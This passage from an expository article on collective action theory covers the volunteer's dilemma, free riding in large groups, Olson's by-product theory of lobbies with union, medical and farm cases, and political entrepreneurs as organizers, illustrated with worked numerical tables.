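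Many goods lie between the sum and the weakest link because members' efforts are partly complementary, meaning that each is more useful when the others also do their part. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel calculated how much a newcomer must value a contest's prize to improve the group's chances of winning it. Suppose a group's two members value the prize at 40 and 10. If efforts add up, only the member who values it at 40 contributes, so a newcomer helps only if they value it at more than 40. As efforts become more complementary, the threshold falls towards 16. Their model is more favourable to group growth than Varian's wall because ten equal efforts achieve ten times as much as one, whereas another stretch of wall makes the city no safer.

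### Conditions and predicted effects

The table gives the predicted effect of adding members when the other conditions stay the same. A plus sign means a larger group does better by the measure in the last column.

| Condition | Sign | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal members, no rivalry, fixed cost of the good | 0 | Whether a member would pay alone |
| Equal members, some rivalry, fixed cost of the good | − | Whether a member would pay alone |
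| Pareto-distributed interests, 1/k above b | + | Chance that someone would pay alone |
| Pareto-distributed interests, 1/k below b | − | Chance that someone would pay alone |
| Competing groups, θ above 1 − α | + | Chance of winning |
| Competing groups, θ below 1 − α | − | Chance of winning |
| Benefit per person falls towards zero, fixed cost of taking part | − in large enough groups | Whether the group provides the good |
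| Unequal costs, required number rises more slowly than n^(2/3) | + in large enough groups | Chance of success |
| Unequal costs, required number rises faster than n^(2/3) | − in large enough groups | Chance of success |
| Equal costs, fixed required number of two or more | − | Chance of success |
| Weakest-link good, identical members | 0 | Amount of the good |
| Weakest-link good, members with different costs | − | Amount of the good |
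| Best-shot good, members with different costs | + | Amount of the good, if the best-placed member acts |

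## Whether the best-placed members of a large group will act

A larger group is more likely to include someone who would gain by paying for a collective good alone. In their calculations, Oliver and Marwell count such people and assume that they will pay. But a person who knows that others are in the same position may wait for one of them to pay, and a larger group is likely to include more such people.

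### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modelled a good that one person can supply for everybody. Each of n people decides whether to volunteer without knowing what the others will do. Everyone receives a benefit of v if at least one person volunteers, and nothing otherwise. Each volunteer gives up c, which is less than v. *Let George Do It* presents the game as a simple model of Olson's worry that a larger group is less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of a collective good.

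In the irrigation example, Kim did better by not paying, whatever her neighbours did. Here a person does best to hold back if someone else will volunteer, but to volunteer if nobody else will. The group would do well if exactly one person volunteered, but identical people cannot tell which of them should do it. The alternative is a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone volunteers with the same probability and nobody could do better by changing their own.

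Let q be the chance that any one person holds back. A volunteer gets v − c for certain. Someone who holds back gets v unless the other n − 1 people all hold back too, which is worth v(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. People will leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal, so q^(n−1) must equal c/v. The chance that all n hold back is therefore

(c/v)^(n/(n−1))

The table shows the results for a benefit of 100 and a cost of 20. For comparison, the last column gives the chance that a computer centre has no user willing to pay the BITNET fee if, on average, one user in a hundred is willing.

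| Members | Chance that each volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers | Chance that nobody would pay the BITNET fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 98% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 90% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 20.0% | 0.004% |

In Diekmann's game the risk that nobody volunteers rises with group size but never exceeds c/v. About 1.6 people volunteer on average in a group of any size, so sometimes two or three volunteer when one would have been enough, and sometimes nobody does. Each member's average payoff is 80, the same as from volunteering for certain, so the chance to free ride is worth nothing to them. If ten people drew lots instead, exactly one would always volunteer, and the average payoff would be 98.

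Diekmann linked the failures to "diffusion of responsibility", which the psychologists Darley and Latané had described in 1968. In experiments, people volunteer less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts, but the rates of volunteering are higher than predicted.

The two models disagree because they assume different things about willingness. In the BITNET calculation, each user has a fixed 1% chance of being willing to contribute, whatever the group's size, so the effort fails only if the centre has no such user. In Diekmann's game, every member would gain by volunteering alone, so the group fails only if they all wait for someone else. A group of a hundred fails one time in five because each member becomes less willing to volunteer as the group grows. If each still volunteered 16% of the time, as in a group of ten, the larger group would fail about once in 58 million attempts.

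The volunteer's dilemma is an exception to a rule Oliver proposed in her 1993 review, that a model shows an effect of group size only if the theorist has built one in. She argued that the effect is negative when, for example, the theorist divides each person's payoff by the size of the group, and that it should be zero or positive when jointness of supply is high. The good in the volunteer's dilemma is fully joint, since neither its cost nor its value to each member changes with group size, yet a larger group is more likely to go without it.

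### When volunteers have different costs

In Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, every member faces the same cost of volunteering. Battaglini and Palfrey also consider a version in which each person's cost can fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and people know only their own. In that version, the chance that somebody volunteers approaches 100% as the group grows.

Suppose the benefit is still 100, but costs are spread evenly between 0 and 40, so the average is still 20. People volunteer if their cost is below a cut-off, which falls from about 9 in a group of ten to about 0.24 in a group of a thousand. People therefore become less willing as the group grows. But the larger group has more members with very low costs, so the average number of volunteers rises from about two to six. The chance that nobody volunteers is 8% in a pair and 10% in a group of three. It then falls to 7% in a group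 of ten, 1.6% in a group of a hundred and 0.2% in a group of a thousand.

This improvement depends on some people being able to volunteer at almost no cost. A person exactly at the cut-off neither gains nor loses by volunteering, so the chance that all the others hold back must equal that person's cost divided by the benefit, v. As the group grows, the cut-off falls towards the lowest possible cost, and the chance of failure approaches that cost divided by v. If costs range from 10 to 30 instead of from 0 to 40, the average is unchanged but a very large group still fails 10% of the time. In Diekmann's game everyone's cost is 20, so the chance of failure approaches 20%.

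Other changes to the game can favour large groups. In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha (2020) assumed that some members are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike relying on unknown odds. The chance of success may then fall with size among small groups, but it reaches 100% in larger ones, where some people always volunteer and others never do. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost of volunteering falls as more people volunteer, so a larger group may be more likely to obtain the good, provided the cost is low enough.

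### Who still gives in a large population

When people can give any amount, they can give less as others give more. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in this case the fraction of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the population grows.

The earlier version of Chamberlin's model shows how this happens if incomes differ. Its members want half of everything they have to take the form of the good, so a member with an income of w gives w/2 − H/2 when the others give H. This rearranges to w − G, where G is the total including the member's own gift. Only people whose income is above the total give anything, and they give the difference. If incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 20, the results are:

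| Members | Contributors | Share who contribute | Total provided | Gift of the richest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 12.8 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 13 | 13% | 17.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% | 19.7 | 0.3 |

A textbook treatment, *Altruism, Free Riding, and Crowding Out of Private Charity*, derives the same kind of cut-off whenever everyone has the same tastes and people want more of both the private and the collective good as they become richer.

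Tastes may differ as well. In *Identifying the free riders*, Andreoni and McGuire (1993) ranked people by how much others would have to supply before they stopped giving. For someone who wants half of everything to go to the good, that amount equals their income. Someone with an income of 10 who wants 70% to go to it will keep giving until others supply about 23, and so will outlast someone with an income of 20 who wants half to go to it. To find the contributors, Andreoni and McGuire work down from the top of the ranking until the people already included would supply enough for the next person to give nothing. They also proved that adding people never reduces the total supply.

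These results fit one part of the theory of the critical mass, since a small minority supplies the good and everyone else free rides. But in the software example, Oliver and Marwell assumed that the most generous users in a large group would give their full amounts. In Andreoni's model, a larger group also has more rich members, but each gives less because the others give too.

Andreoni did not think the model described real charity. *Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung 2024) recounts that he pointed to surveys in which more than 85% of American households gave to charity. In 1971 even the poorest quarter gave an average of $70. Studies had also found that an extra dollar of government spending on charitable activities reduced private giving by only 5 to 28 cents, while the model predicts a reduction of nearly a dollar. Real donors evidently rely on one another much less than the 140 contributors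 in the table, who would cut their own gifts by more than 99 cents for each dollar from outside the group.

Andreoni concluded that a realistic model needs motives other than altruism, which here means the wish to see more of the good provided. Chung defends altruism as an explanation for giving by dropping the assumption that all donations go to a single good. One person may give to protect animals and another to support journalism, so each can free ride only on people who favour the same cause. In Chung's example of a growing city, if newcomers care most about the causes that residents already support, each cause gains more and more potential donors, and the share of income that people give falls towards zero. But giving need not die out if newcomers bring new causes, so that the number of people per cause stays limited.

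Chung's argument can explain why so many people in a large country give to some cause or other, but it explains less well why a single cause has a great many donors. Around 2000, for example, more than a million people a year gave to National Public Radio, an American broadcaster that anyone can hear for free, and most of them gave less than $100.

### When the group needs several contributors

A collective good may need more than one volunteer. In the September 2024 *Journal of Political Economy*, Battaglini and Palfrey published an n^(2/3) threshold for how fast the required number, m, can grow with group size, n. This threshold applies to the best symmetric equilibrium. Whenever m is more than one, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody takes part, because one person acting alone would achieve nothing. A large group that needs only a few contributors can therefore still fail if its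 members expect it to.

Their paper includes a small example of what an organization can add. Ten people want to hold an event at a community centre, and three of them must give up an afternoon to prepare it. The event is worth $50 to each person, and giving up an afternoon costs each of them between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely.

Without an organization, nobody turns up. Suppose everyone with a cost below $12.50 planned to go. There would be a 22% chance that exactly two of the other nine went, in which case one more person would make the difference. Going would then be worth about $11, which is too little for someone whose afternoon costs $12.49. The same problem arises at every other cut-off.

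An organizer could pick three people at random. Everyone would agree to this in advance, because even someone who values the afternoon at $100 has only a 30% chance of having to give it up, so the expected cost is $30 for an event worth $50. But half of the people have costs above $50 and would refuse if picked, so the method works only if the organization can force them to take part.

Battaglini and Palfrey's "volunteer-based organization", which calls on volunteers only if enough come forward, works without force. If more than three people volunteer, it picks three at random. Those picked have good reason to go because each knows that the event depends on them. Some people still pretend to be unwilling, hoping that others will do the work. Under Battaglini and Palfrey's equations, people in this example volunteer if they value their afternoon at less than about $26, and the event takes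 place about half the time. The same ten people would never hold the event without an organization and would always hold it if the organization could compel them.

The benefit of having an organization can be much greater in larger groups. In another of Battaglini and Palfrey's examples, the required number of contributors grows as n^0.85, faster than the threshold allows. It is about 18 in a group of 200 and about 500 in a group of 10,000. Groups of 200 or more always fail without an organization, but a group of more than 10,000 still succeeds over 20% of the time if it has one. Even organized groups eventually fail as they keep growing, so Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that societies of tens of millions need a government that can use compulsion to provide goods of this kind.

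In the model, the organization already exists and costs nothing to run. When Battaglini and Palfrey let members decide whether to form one, they found that a larger group forms one only if the good is worth more to each member. Leaders who bring contributors together may have their own reasons for bearing the cost of organizing.

### Criticisms of critical-mass models

Several critics of Oliver and Marwell have questioned how people in their models decide. Michael Macy, whose work Oliver and Marwell discuss in their 2001 review, replaced people who calculate future benefits with people who repeat whatever has worked for them before. Cooperation in Macy's models can begin when several people happen to contribute at the same time. The population then settles into permanent contributors and permanent free riders. Oliver and Marwell considered this work a major advance, but could not tell how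 much of the difference in results came from the learning rule, because Macy did not compare the two kinds of decision using the same production function.

Roger Gould assumed that people dislike exploiting others and so give some fraction of what others give on average. One person's gift then encourages more gifts, the reverse of what happens in Andreoni's model. Whether giving spreads depends on who gives first. If the best-connected member does, adding ties to a sparse network increases giving, but adding many more reduces it. The extra ties link people to others who have given nothing, which lowers the average on which they base their own gifts.

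Kim and Bearman let people's interest in the good change as well. People become more interested when a network neighbour who cares more about the good than they do contributes, and less interested when a neighbour who cares less fails to contribute. In their model, collective action occurs only if the most interested members also tend to be the best connected. This limits large groups more seriously than the condition in Marwell and colleagues' simulations, where a well-connected but indifferent person only made success less likely. A group might contain hundreds of highly interested people and still do nothing if they were all poorly connected.

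Oliver and Marwell replied that Kim and Bearman had misrepresented them by ignoring the difference between accelerating and decelerating production functions. The volunteer's dilemma is an extreme case of a decelerating function, since the first contribution supplies the whole good and later ones add nothing. Oliver and Marwell expected free riding in such cases, but when they calculated how large groups benefit from having more potential contributors, they left out the possibility that these people wait for one another.

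The review also classified 223 citations of the theory in journal articles. About two-thirds mentioned it only in passing, 57 referred to a specific claim (about 15 of these referred to group size), and 19 summarized the theory in detail or built on it. In an early application, Thorn and Connolly ran an experiment in which people could pay to add information to a shared database. They expected larger groups to contribute less, but found that size had no effect.

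Oliver and Marwell criticized the whole field, including themselves, for tending to show that a new model could produce a different result without changing one assumption at a time to find out why. They continued to defend the importance of the production function and the observation that small groups of people are often at the core of collective action.

### How much waiting reduces the advantage of size

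To combine the BITNET example with the volunteer's dilemma, suppose that one user in a hundred can pay the fee, that each user knows only their own position, and that the fee is 20% of what the connection is worth to someone who can pay. At a centre with up to about 160 users, anyone who can pay should do so, because the chance that nobody else will pay is above 20%. Oliver and Marwell's formula then applies without correction, and a centre with a hundred users has a 63% chance of a connection. At larger centres, people who could pay sometimes hold back in the hope that someone else will. The chance of a connection therefore stays at about 80% instead of rising to nearly 100%.

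In this calculation, waiting limits the advantage of size but does not reverse it. The chance that someone pays can be no higher than 1 − c/v, where c is the cost and v is the stake of each member who could pay. Hardin's industrialist stood to gain $15 million from a gift of $27,000. If many industrialists were in that position, each might hope that another would pay, but the chance that none did would be only about 0.2%. Waiting matters much more when the best-placed members would gain only slightly by acting. If the cost were 90% of the benefit, even a group with thousands of willing payers would fail 90% of the time.

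The risk that everyone will wait for someone else to act also depends on whether people can see what others have done. In Oliver and Marwell's models, people decide in turn, knowing what has already been contributed. If one person can supply the good alone, the last person able to do so will see that nobody else has and will supply it, so waiting only delays the good. The risk returns when there is a deadline. For example, people who want someone to phone a legislator before a vote the next morning may not learn that nobody called until after the vote.

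## Selective incentives and the by-product theory

By Olson's argument, latent groups should not organize, because nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Yet when he wrote, American workers, doctors and farmers all had large organizations with strong lobbies in Washington. He argued that people join such organizations for something other than the collective good.

A tariff or a wage rise benefits contributors and noncontributors alike, whereas a selective incentive depends on whether a person contributes. Positive selective incentives reward contributors, for example with cheap insurance or a professional journal, and negative ones penalise noncontributors, for example with a fine or the loss of a job. Social incentives can be either, since friends can honour a person who helps and shun one who does not.

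### The member's decision

Suppose an association lobbies for a law that would be worth $500 to each of 10,000 people. Dues are $100 a year, and each person's dues raise the chance of success by one in 10,000. A person who weighs only the law will pay if

b > d

where d is the dues and b is what the person gains from the difference that their own dues make. Here b is 5 cents, so nobody pays. With a selective incentive worth s, the condition becomes

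b + s > d

The incentive therefore has to be worth at least $99.95, almost the whole of the dues. Olson made this requirement part of his definition, counting a reward or penalty as a selective incentive only if it outweighs the person's share of the cost. The same rule applies to penalties, but people may hope to escape them. A $150 fine would make people pay only if they thought they had at least about a two-in-three chance of being caught.

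### Social pressure and federations

Friends who share an interest can press one another to do their part, and a club can expel a member who does not. Olson thought such pressure worked only where people meet face to face. In a large group, most members are strangers and have no friendship to withdraw. They also have little cause for resentment, since one person's failure to help has no effect the others can notice. In an industry with only a few firms, the others may bitterly resent one that cuts its price. But among thousands of farmers, the one who grows the most usually has the highest standing in the neighbourhood, even though that farmer does the most to lower the price.

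Propaganda might create similar pressure among strangers, but a group has to be organized before it can pay for propaganda.

Large groups can still use social pressure if they consist of many small ones. Suppose 100,000 workers belong to 2,000 local branches of 50 people each. Within a branch, everyone knows who has paid. The branches still face the free-rider problem, because each is only one of 2,000 and would get the benefits of a national union without supporting it. The national union therefore has to offer the branches something it can withhold, such as expert advice or money from a central strike fund. The branches then collect from their members using social pressure, which the national union cannot apply itself.

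This arrangement weakens if branches grow. By the 1960s, many union branches had more than a thousand members. Researchers who studied several of these branches found that they could not compete with other social activities in town. Some branches spent a tenth of their treasury on a single party so that members would feel they were getting something for their dues.

### How a service pays for a lobby

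The by-product theory says that large lobbies live on the surplus from something else, which people either want to buy or have to join in order to get. Let v be what a service is worth to a member, k what it costs to provide, and L what the organization spends on lobbying per member. If the organization charges k + L, a person joins when v is greater than k + L, or

v − k > L

An insurance policy that is worth $300 to a farmer and costs $220 to provide can support up to $80 of lobbying. If membership is compulsory, the amount a group can charge depends on the penalty for staying out. A worker who would lose their job by leaving the union will pay any dues smaller than that loss.

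An organization that only lobbies therefore cannot mobilize a latent group, because it has nothing to sell and a democracy will seldom let it force people to join. Olson also concluded that, since members join for the service, leaders can take political positions that many members dislike without losing them, so long as the service remains worth the price. The theory applies only to latent groups, because smaller groups can often pay for a lobby directly. Many trade associations also sell services, such as credit references and help with collecting bills, but for them the services are an additional advantage.

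### Unions, doctors and farmers

Labour unions depend mainly on negative incentives. During a strike, the strikers lose their pay while anyone who keeps working earns at least as much as before, and both get the higher wage if the strike succeeds. Olson saw this as the reason for picket lines and for much of the violence in labour history. It also explains the closed shop, a workplace where the employer may hire only union members. Carters in New York apparently had one as early as 1667. By the 1960s, arrangements that made it hard to avoid membership covered about 95% of unionized American workers.

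Workers supported compulsory union membership in secret ballots. In the first four months after the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 required a vote, unions won all but four of 664 elections, with more than 90% of employees in favour. Yet in the union branches that researchers studied, often fewer than 5% of members came to meetings. These findings are consistent, just as drivers might vote to require an antipollution device that few of them would buy voluntarily. Czech (2016), in *Mancur Olson's Collective Action Theory 50 Years Later*, stresses that this reasoning applies equally to union dues and taxes, so nobody can consistently accept taxes while objecting to dues merely because dues are compulsory.

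Unions have also used rewards. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in 1851 and the first large national union in Britain to last, paid its members sickness, unemployment and retirement benefits. American railway unions sold insurance when accidents were so common that many insurers would not cover railway workers.

The American Medical Association relied more on rewards. Doctors sued for malpractice needed other doctors to testify for them, and members of the local medical society testified for one another. Nonmembers had trouble finding witnesses and paid more for insurance. The association also published a journal. In a Michigan survey, 89% of doctors received it, and fewer than 30% read any medical literature other than that journal and the state society's. Drug companies' advertisements in the journal brought in much of the association's revenue. Olson contrasted doctors with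 college professors, who got their journals and conferences from separate learned societies. The association that represented professors politically had nothing comparable to sell, and it never gained anything like the doctors' power.

The Farm Bureau is the best test of the theory, because the rewards of membership changed several times. It grew out of a 1914 law under which the federal government helped pay for "county agents", who taught farmers better methods. Many states would fund an agent only in counties where farmers had formed an association, and these associations became the Farm Bureau. Members had priority for the agent's time. By 1921 the national federation had 466,000 members.

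Critics then objected to a lobby that was partly funded with public money, and a new agreement limited what the agents could do for it. Membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, although in those years the Farm Bureau was helping to pass laws that farmers wanted. If people had joined for the lobbying, membership should have risen. The evidence is ambiguous, because farm incomes were low for much of this period and some farmers may have left to save money.

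Comparing Illinois with neighbouring Iowa deals with part of that difficulty. The Illinois Farm Bureau set up insurance companies and cooperatives that it controlled. The insurers generally sold only to members, and the cooperatives generally paid their yearly dividends only to members, so staying out could cost a farmer far more than the dues. Illinois had a tenth fewer members than Iowa in 1925 but twice as many by 1933, though the farm slump had hit both states. Other states copied the system, and national membership reached 1,275,000 in 1947.

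The National Farmers Organization tried to do without such services. It advertised that it "insures your income instead of your car" and asked farmers to hold back their crops until prices rose. It had trouble finding members, and its holding actions had failed up to the time Olson wrote. He said that its success, if it ever came without violence or other selective incentives, would tend to refute his theory.

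### Competition from sellers who do not lobby

If the farmer's insurance costs $220 to provide and the association charges $250, the extra $30 pays for lobbying. A rival that does no lobbying can sell the same policy for $225. The farmer who switches saves $25 and gives up practically nothing, because one customer's $30 hardly affects the lobbying. If all the farmers reason this way, the association loses either its customers or its surplus. To survive, it needs a cost or quality advantage over its rivals that is worth more than L to each member. The condition v − k > L is not enough, because a rival can offer v − k without deducting L.

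Olson conceded in a footnote that an organization in a perfectly competitive market would have nothing to spare for a lobby. He replied that most markets are not perfectly competitive, and that lobbying can itself help the business, for instance by winning it lower taxes. His cases partly support this reply. No insurance company could make the members of a county medical society testify for a non-member. The Farm Bureau's cooperatives received favourable tax treatment, and its car insurers may have had customers who cost less to insure, because farmers drove less in heavy traffic. But he also reported that private insurers and government social security had made union insurance much less useful for attracting members, as the objection about competition predicts.

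Later economists formalized the theory. Mayer (2002), in *On the Efficiency of By-Product Lobbying*, treats the association as a monopolist in the private good. The association can raise more for lobbying by charging members different prices, and it is well placed to do so because it knows more about them than an outside seller would. For example, a trade association that knows each firm's size can charge larger firms more for the same advice.

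This leaves open what happens when the association has competitors. Pecorino (2001), in *Can by-product lobbying firms compete?*, examined this in a model of monopolistic competition, where many firms sell similar but not identical products. In that model, a by-product firm can compete with firms that keep their profits, because it can charge slightly more without losing every customer, which would happen if the products were identical. The objection is therefore decisive for standard products that anyone can supply, but not for products that some buyers prefer or that only the association can offer.

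Selling a private service gives a large group a way to fund lobbying, but the group is still at a disadvantage if the collective good is rival. *By-product lobbying with rival public goods* (Pecorino 2010) finds that a larger population gets less of the collective good if the good is at all rival and the number of by-product firms stays the same. More by-product firms raise provision if the population stays the same. If both grow in proportion, the result depends on how rival the good is.

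Free riding may be less of a problem for business lobbies than the by-product theory implies. Stigler (1974), in *Free Riders and Collective Action*, argued that firms in an industry often have different interests, which gives many of them a substantial reason to take part. For example, a firm that makes an unusual kind of steel cannot rely on the makers of ordinary steel to ask for a tariff on its product. This helps explain why small firms join trade associations that large firms could pay for without them. The argument is less useful for explaining collective action among wheat farmers or factory workers, whose interests are much alike.

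### Who pays for the incentives

Someone has to fund rewards and carry out penalties. If a union's threat to shun strikebreakers keeps a strike going, every worker benefits, including those who leave the shunning to others. The incentive is then itself a collective good, and people may free ride on providing it. Theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem. If the members of a latent group will not contribute to a lobby, it is not obvious why they would contribute to a system of rewards and penalties that gets others to do so. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer were among those who made this argument, and Olson answered their 1970 article on the subject in his appendix.

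The problem is real, but it can be easier to solve than the original one. In the irrigation example, Kim loses $2 if she puts in $10 herself, but her crop rises by $8 if a neighbour puts in $10. She would therefore gain by spending less than $8 to persuade or press that neighbour to pay, even though she would not pay herself. The other farmers may still hope that somebody else will do the persuading. In the association with 10,000 potential members, one more person's dues are worth only 5 cents to anyone else, which would not justify a phone call. Members are thus likely to enforce contributions on one another in small groups, or where enforcement takes almost no effort, such as giving a cold look.

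The objection applies less to rewards that people buy than to penalties. An insurance scheme whose customers pay more than it costs can finance itself without donations once it is running, but someone still has to pay to start it. Government money covered much of that cost for the Farm Bureau. In other cases, an organizer may put up the money in the hope of private gain.

Workers cannot impose a closed shop until they have a union, so compulsion cannot explain the first unions. Olson's answer was that a few workers in a small shop can organize voluntarily, make membership compulsory there, and then expand or combine with other small unions. This fits the history, since unions did begin in small workplaces. It also makes the large organization depend on earlier small ones, so the by-product theory is not entirely independent of the group-size thesis.

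Whether rewards or penalties are cheaper depends on how many people have to contribute. In *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980), Pamela Oliver pointed out that a group pays for rewards when people cooperate and for penalties when they do not. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, and it costs $20 to reward or to punish one of them:

| Members who contribute | Cost of rewarding them | Cost of punishing the others |
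|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 | $19,800 |
| 500 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 990 | $19,800 | $200 |

Rewards suit a good that needs only a few contributors, and penalties suit one that needs nearly everyone. If everyone believes a threat and obeys it, the group never has to carry it out and only has to monitor its members. If most people defy it, punishing them all may cost more than the good is worth. Rewards also give organizers a reason to keep the number of contributors small, unless one more reward costs very little, as with an extra copy of a journal. Penalties cause resentment, which can damage the cooperation they enforce.

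The cases fit this pattern fairly well. A strike fails if many people keep working, and unions relied on picket lines and compulsory membership. A medical lobby can do its work without every doctor's dues, and the doctors' association relied more on benefits.

### Members who join for political reasons

The by-product theory also makes a claim about members' motives. To examine it, the political scientist Terry Moe surveyed members of five Minnesota associations, two farm organizations and three business groups, for *The Organization of Interests* (1980). Services mattered to members, as the theory predicts, but many also gave the association's political work as a reason for belonging, and many thought their own contribution made a difference to its success.

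Moe explained this by arguing that people act on what they believe about their influence, and that these beliefs may be very wrong. Suppose a farmer thinks that paying dues raises the chance of the $500 law by one in ten, when the real figure is one in 10,000. The farmer then puts b at $50 instead of 5 cents. Adding a service worth $60 is enough to justify dues of $100, though neither benefit would be enough alone. If Moe is right, a lobby's political record does affect its membership, and its leaders are less free to ignore members' opinions than the by-product theory implies.

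A defender of Olson can reply that people's stated reasons are weak evidence of what they would do. Someone who joined for the insurance may well come to approve of the lobbying and mention it to an interviewer. A survey of members also leaves out everyone who agreed with the association's politics but did not join, the people the theory is mainly about. The Farm Bureau's history provides evidence about behaviour, and it supports Olson. Membership fell while the lobby was winning laws for farmers, and it grew quickly in periods when polls and elections suggested that the Bureau's policies were least popular with them.

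One could also defend the theory by counting a good conscience as a selective incentive for members who pay dues out of conviction, since people who do not pay do not have it. Olson accepted this logic but declined to use it to explain any of his cases. He argued that nobody can prove a person's motive, so a theory that relied on moral satisfaction might be untestable. Members who join out of conviction, or because they overrate their own influence, are therefore exceptions to the theory in the form he defended.

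Olson argued that if workers are as self-interested as consumers and businesses, laws against compulsory union membership "would bring about the death of trade unions". The US Supreme Court created a test of this argument in 2018, when it ruled in *Janus v. AFSCME* that public-sector unions could no longer charge fees to workers who declined to join. In states that had allowed the fees, workers had saved little by leaving the union, but after the ruling they saved the full dues. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 34.4% of public-sector workers belonged to unions in 2017 and 32.5% in 2023.

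The drop is much smaller than the prediction suggests, partly because many states had already banned such fees, so the national figure understates the ruling's effect elsewhere. Inertia may also have kept some members paying, and unions can still reserve benefits such as legal help for members. But the law generally requires a union to bargain for nonmembers too, so members can save a lot by quitting and still be represented. The number who stayed suggests that habit, loyalty to colleagues or belief in the union can hold a large organization together for at least several years after compulsion ends.

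## Political entrepreneurs and patrons as organizers of large groups

Selective incentives can keep a large organization going, but someone has to set it up before it has insurance to sell or the power to make people join. Between 1966 and 1971 several writers argued that people do this for private gain, much as others start businesses. A political entrepreneur organizes a group's collective action in return for income, office or another private gain. If that gain grows with group size, large groups should attract more organizers than small ones, which would weaken the group-size thesis.

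### Votes, sales and surpluses

Wagner's (1966) review of Olson's book, *Pressure groups and political entrepreneurs*, agreed that large groups tend not to form unless they offer members some private service. But it complained that Olson had neglected the institutions through which people deal with one another, such as elections. A politician who wants votes may propose laws that help consumers or farm labourers even if no lobby asks for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Senator Howard Metzenbaum, who worked for laws to help the poor and the unions. He was neither poor nor a working union member, but he gained if these groups voted to keep him in office.

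A politician who seeks votes by providing a collective good has two advantages over someone starting a lobby. Taxes pay for the good, so nobody has to collect contributions, and voting is much less of a burden on supporters than paying dues. Suppose a law would save a million consumers $10 each and cost a hundred firms $100,000 each. Each side has $10 million at stake, but only the firms are likely to organize. Still, if the law wins over 1% of the consumers, its sponsor gains 10,000 votes. This advantage is limited because a consumer with $10 at stake and one vote among millions has little reason to find out who sponsored the law, while each firm has a strong reason to remember.

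The political scientist Robert Salisbury's *An Exchange Theory of Interest Groups* (1969) focuses on the founders of associations rather than on politicians. In this theory, an organizer invests capital in a set of benefits and offers them to potential members at a price. The benefits may be material, such as cheap supplies, or they may be good company or the chance to express a belief. The association survives only while members find the benefits worth the dues and the dues provide the organizer with a living, often through a salaried post. The political scientist Sabatier places this theory close to Olson's because Salisbury, too, treated material self-interest as the main motive. Most later scholars kept the idea of exchange but gave more weight to political beliefs and to the cost of information.

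Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Young (1971), in *Political Leadership and Collective Goods*, applied the idea to the collective good itself. In their account, a leader collects contributions from people who want a good such as defence, clean air or highways, spends part of the money supplying it, and keeps the rest. Someone will take the job if the expected receipts exceed the costs.

### A leader's accounts

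Suppose a campaign for a new law costs $50,000, however many people would benefit. An organizer writes to everyone with an interest in the law, at $1 a letter, and one person in ten replies by joining and paying $20. The accounts then depend on the size of the interest group:

| People with an interest | Members who pay | Revenue | Cost of letters | Cost of campaign | Organizer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
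| 10,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | −$40,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $950,000 |

In general, if a group has N people, a fraction p of them pay dues of d, each letter costs k and the campaign costs C, the surplus is

N(pd − k) − C

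Each letter costs $1 and brings in $2 on average, so each additional person with an interest in the law earns the organizer $1. The group of 10,000 would bring in only $10,000 after the cost of the letters, too little for anyone to organize it for profit, but a group of a million would bring in $1 million, even though nine in ten of its members free ride.

The result depends on jointness of supply. If the campaign cost $1 for each person who would benefit, instead of $50,000 in all, it would use up the whole margin, and no group would be large enough to yield a surplus. The result also depends on the response rate. If only 4% of people joined, each letter would bring in 80 cents, which is less than it cost to send. Because group size multiplies the profit or loss on each person, writing to a million people would then lose the organizer $200,000 before the campaign began.

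Competition may limit what the organizer keeps. In the group of a million, a rival with the same number of members could cover its costs with dues of $10.50. But the rival would first have to win those members over, and a member who is tired of paying $20 can also quit without joining the rival and still benefit from the law.

### What changes for the member

The accounts take it for granted that one person in ten will pay. An organizer has several ways of bringing this about.

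One way a political entrepreneur can organize a group is to arrange an all-or-none agreement. Suppose a good costs $100 and is worth $15 to each of ten people. Nobody would buy it alone. The entrepreneur offers to supply it if all ten pay $12, and to refund everyone if anybody refuses. Because a single refusal would prevent the purchase, each person gains $3 by paying, and the entrepreneur keeps $20.

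The same offer works badly in a large group, because the organizer cannot count on everyone. Suppose a thousand people face the same prices and the organizer asks for only 900 pledges. If each of the others has a 90% chance of pledging, there is about a 4% chance that one member's pledge will determine whether the total reaches 900, so the pledge is worth 63 cents to that member. But it costs more than $6 on average, because the member has a better than even chance of having to pay the $12, so a self-interested member would refuse.

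An organizer can also encourage the belief, which Moe found among many association members, that one person's dues make a real difference. In a group of thousands this is nearly always false, so an organizer who lives on dues has a motive to exaggerate. But the organizer can sometimes make the belief more accurate, such as by finding a donor to match each gift or by securing early contributions so that later ones achieve more. Arce (2001), in *Leadership and the Aggregation of International Collective Action*, models a leader whose first contribution others then match, and cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a case where leadership mattered.

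Third, the organizer pays to contact members. A member who wrote to all the others would bear the whole cost of the letters but receive only one share of the benefit. An organizer who collects dues from those who reply has a reason to write to strangers, and so depends less on network ties than an ordinary member would.

### Olson's reply and Hardin's objection

Olson welcomed the idea in his 1971 appendix but denied that it contradicted his theory. He argued that when the members of a small group cannot agree on terms, someone they trust or fear, or who can tell which of them is bluffing, may find an arrangement that suits everybody.

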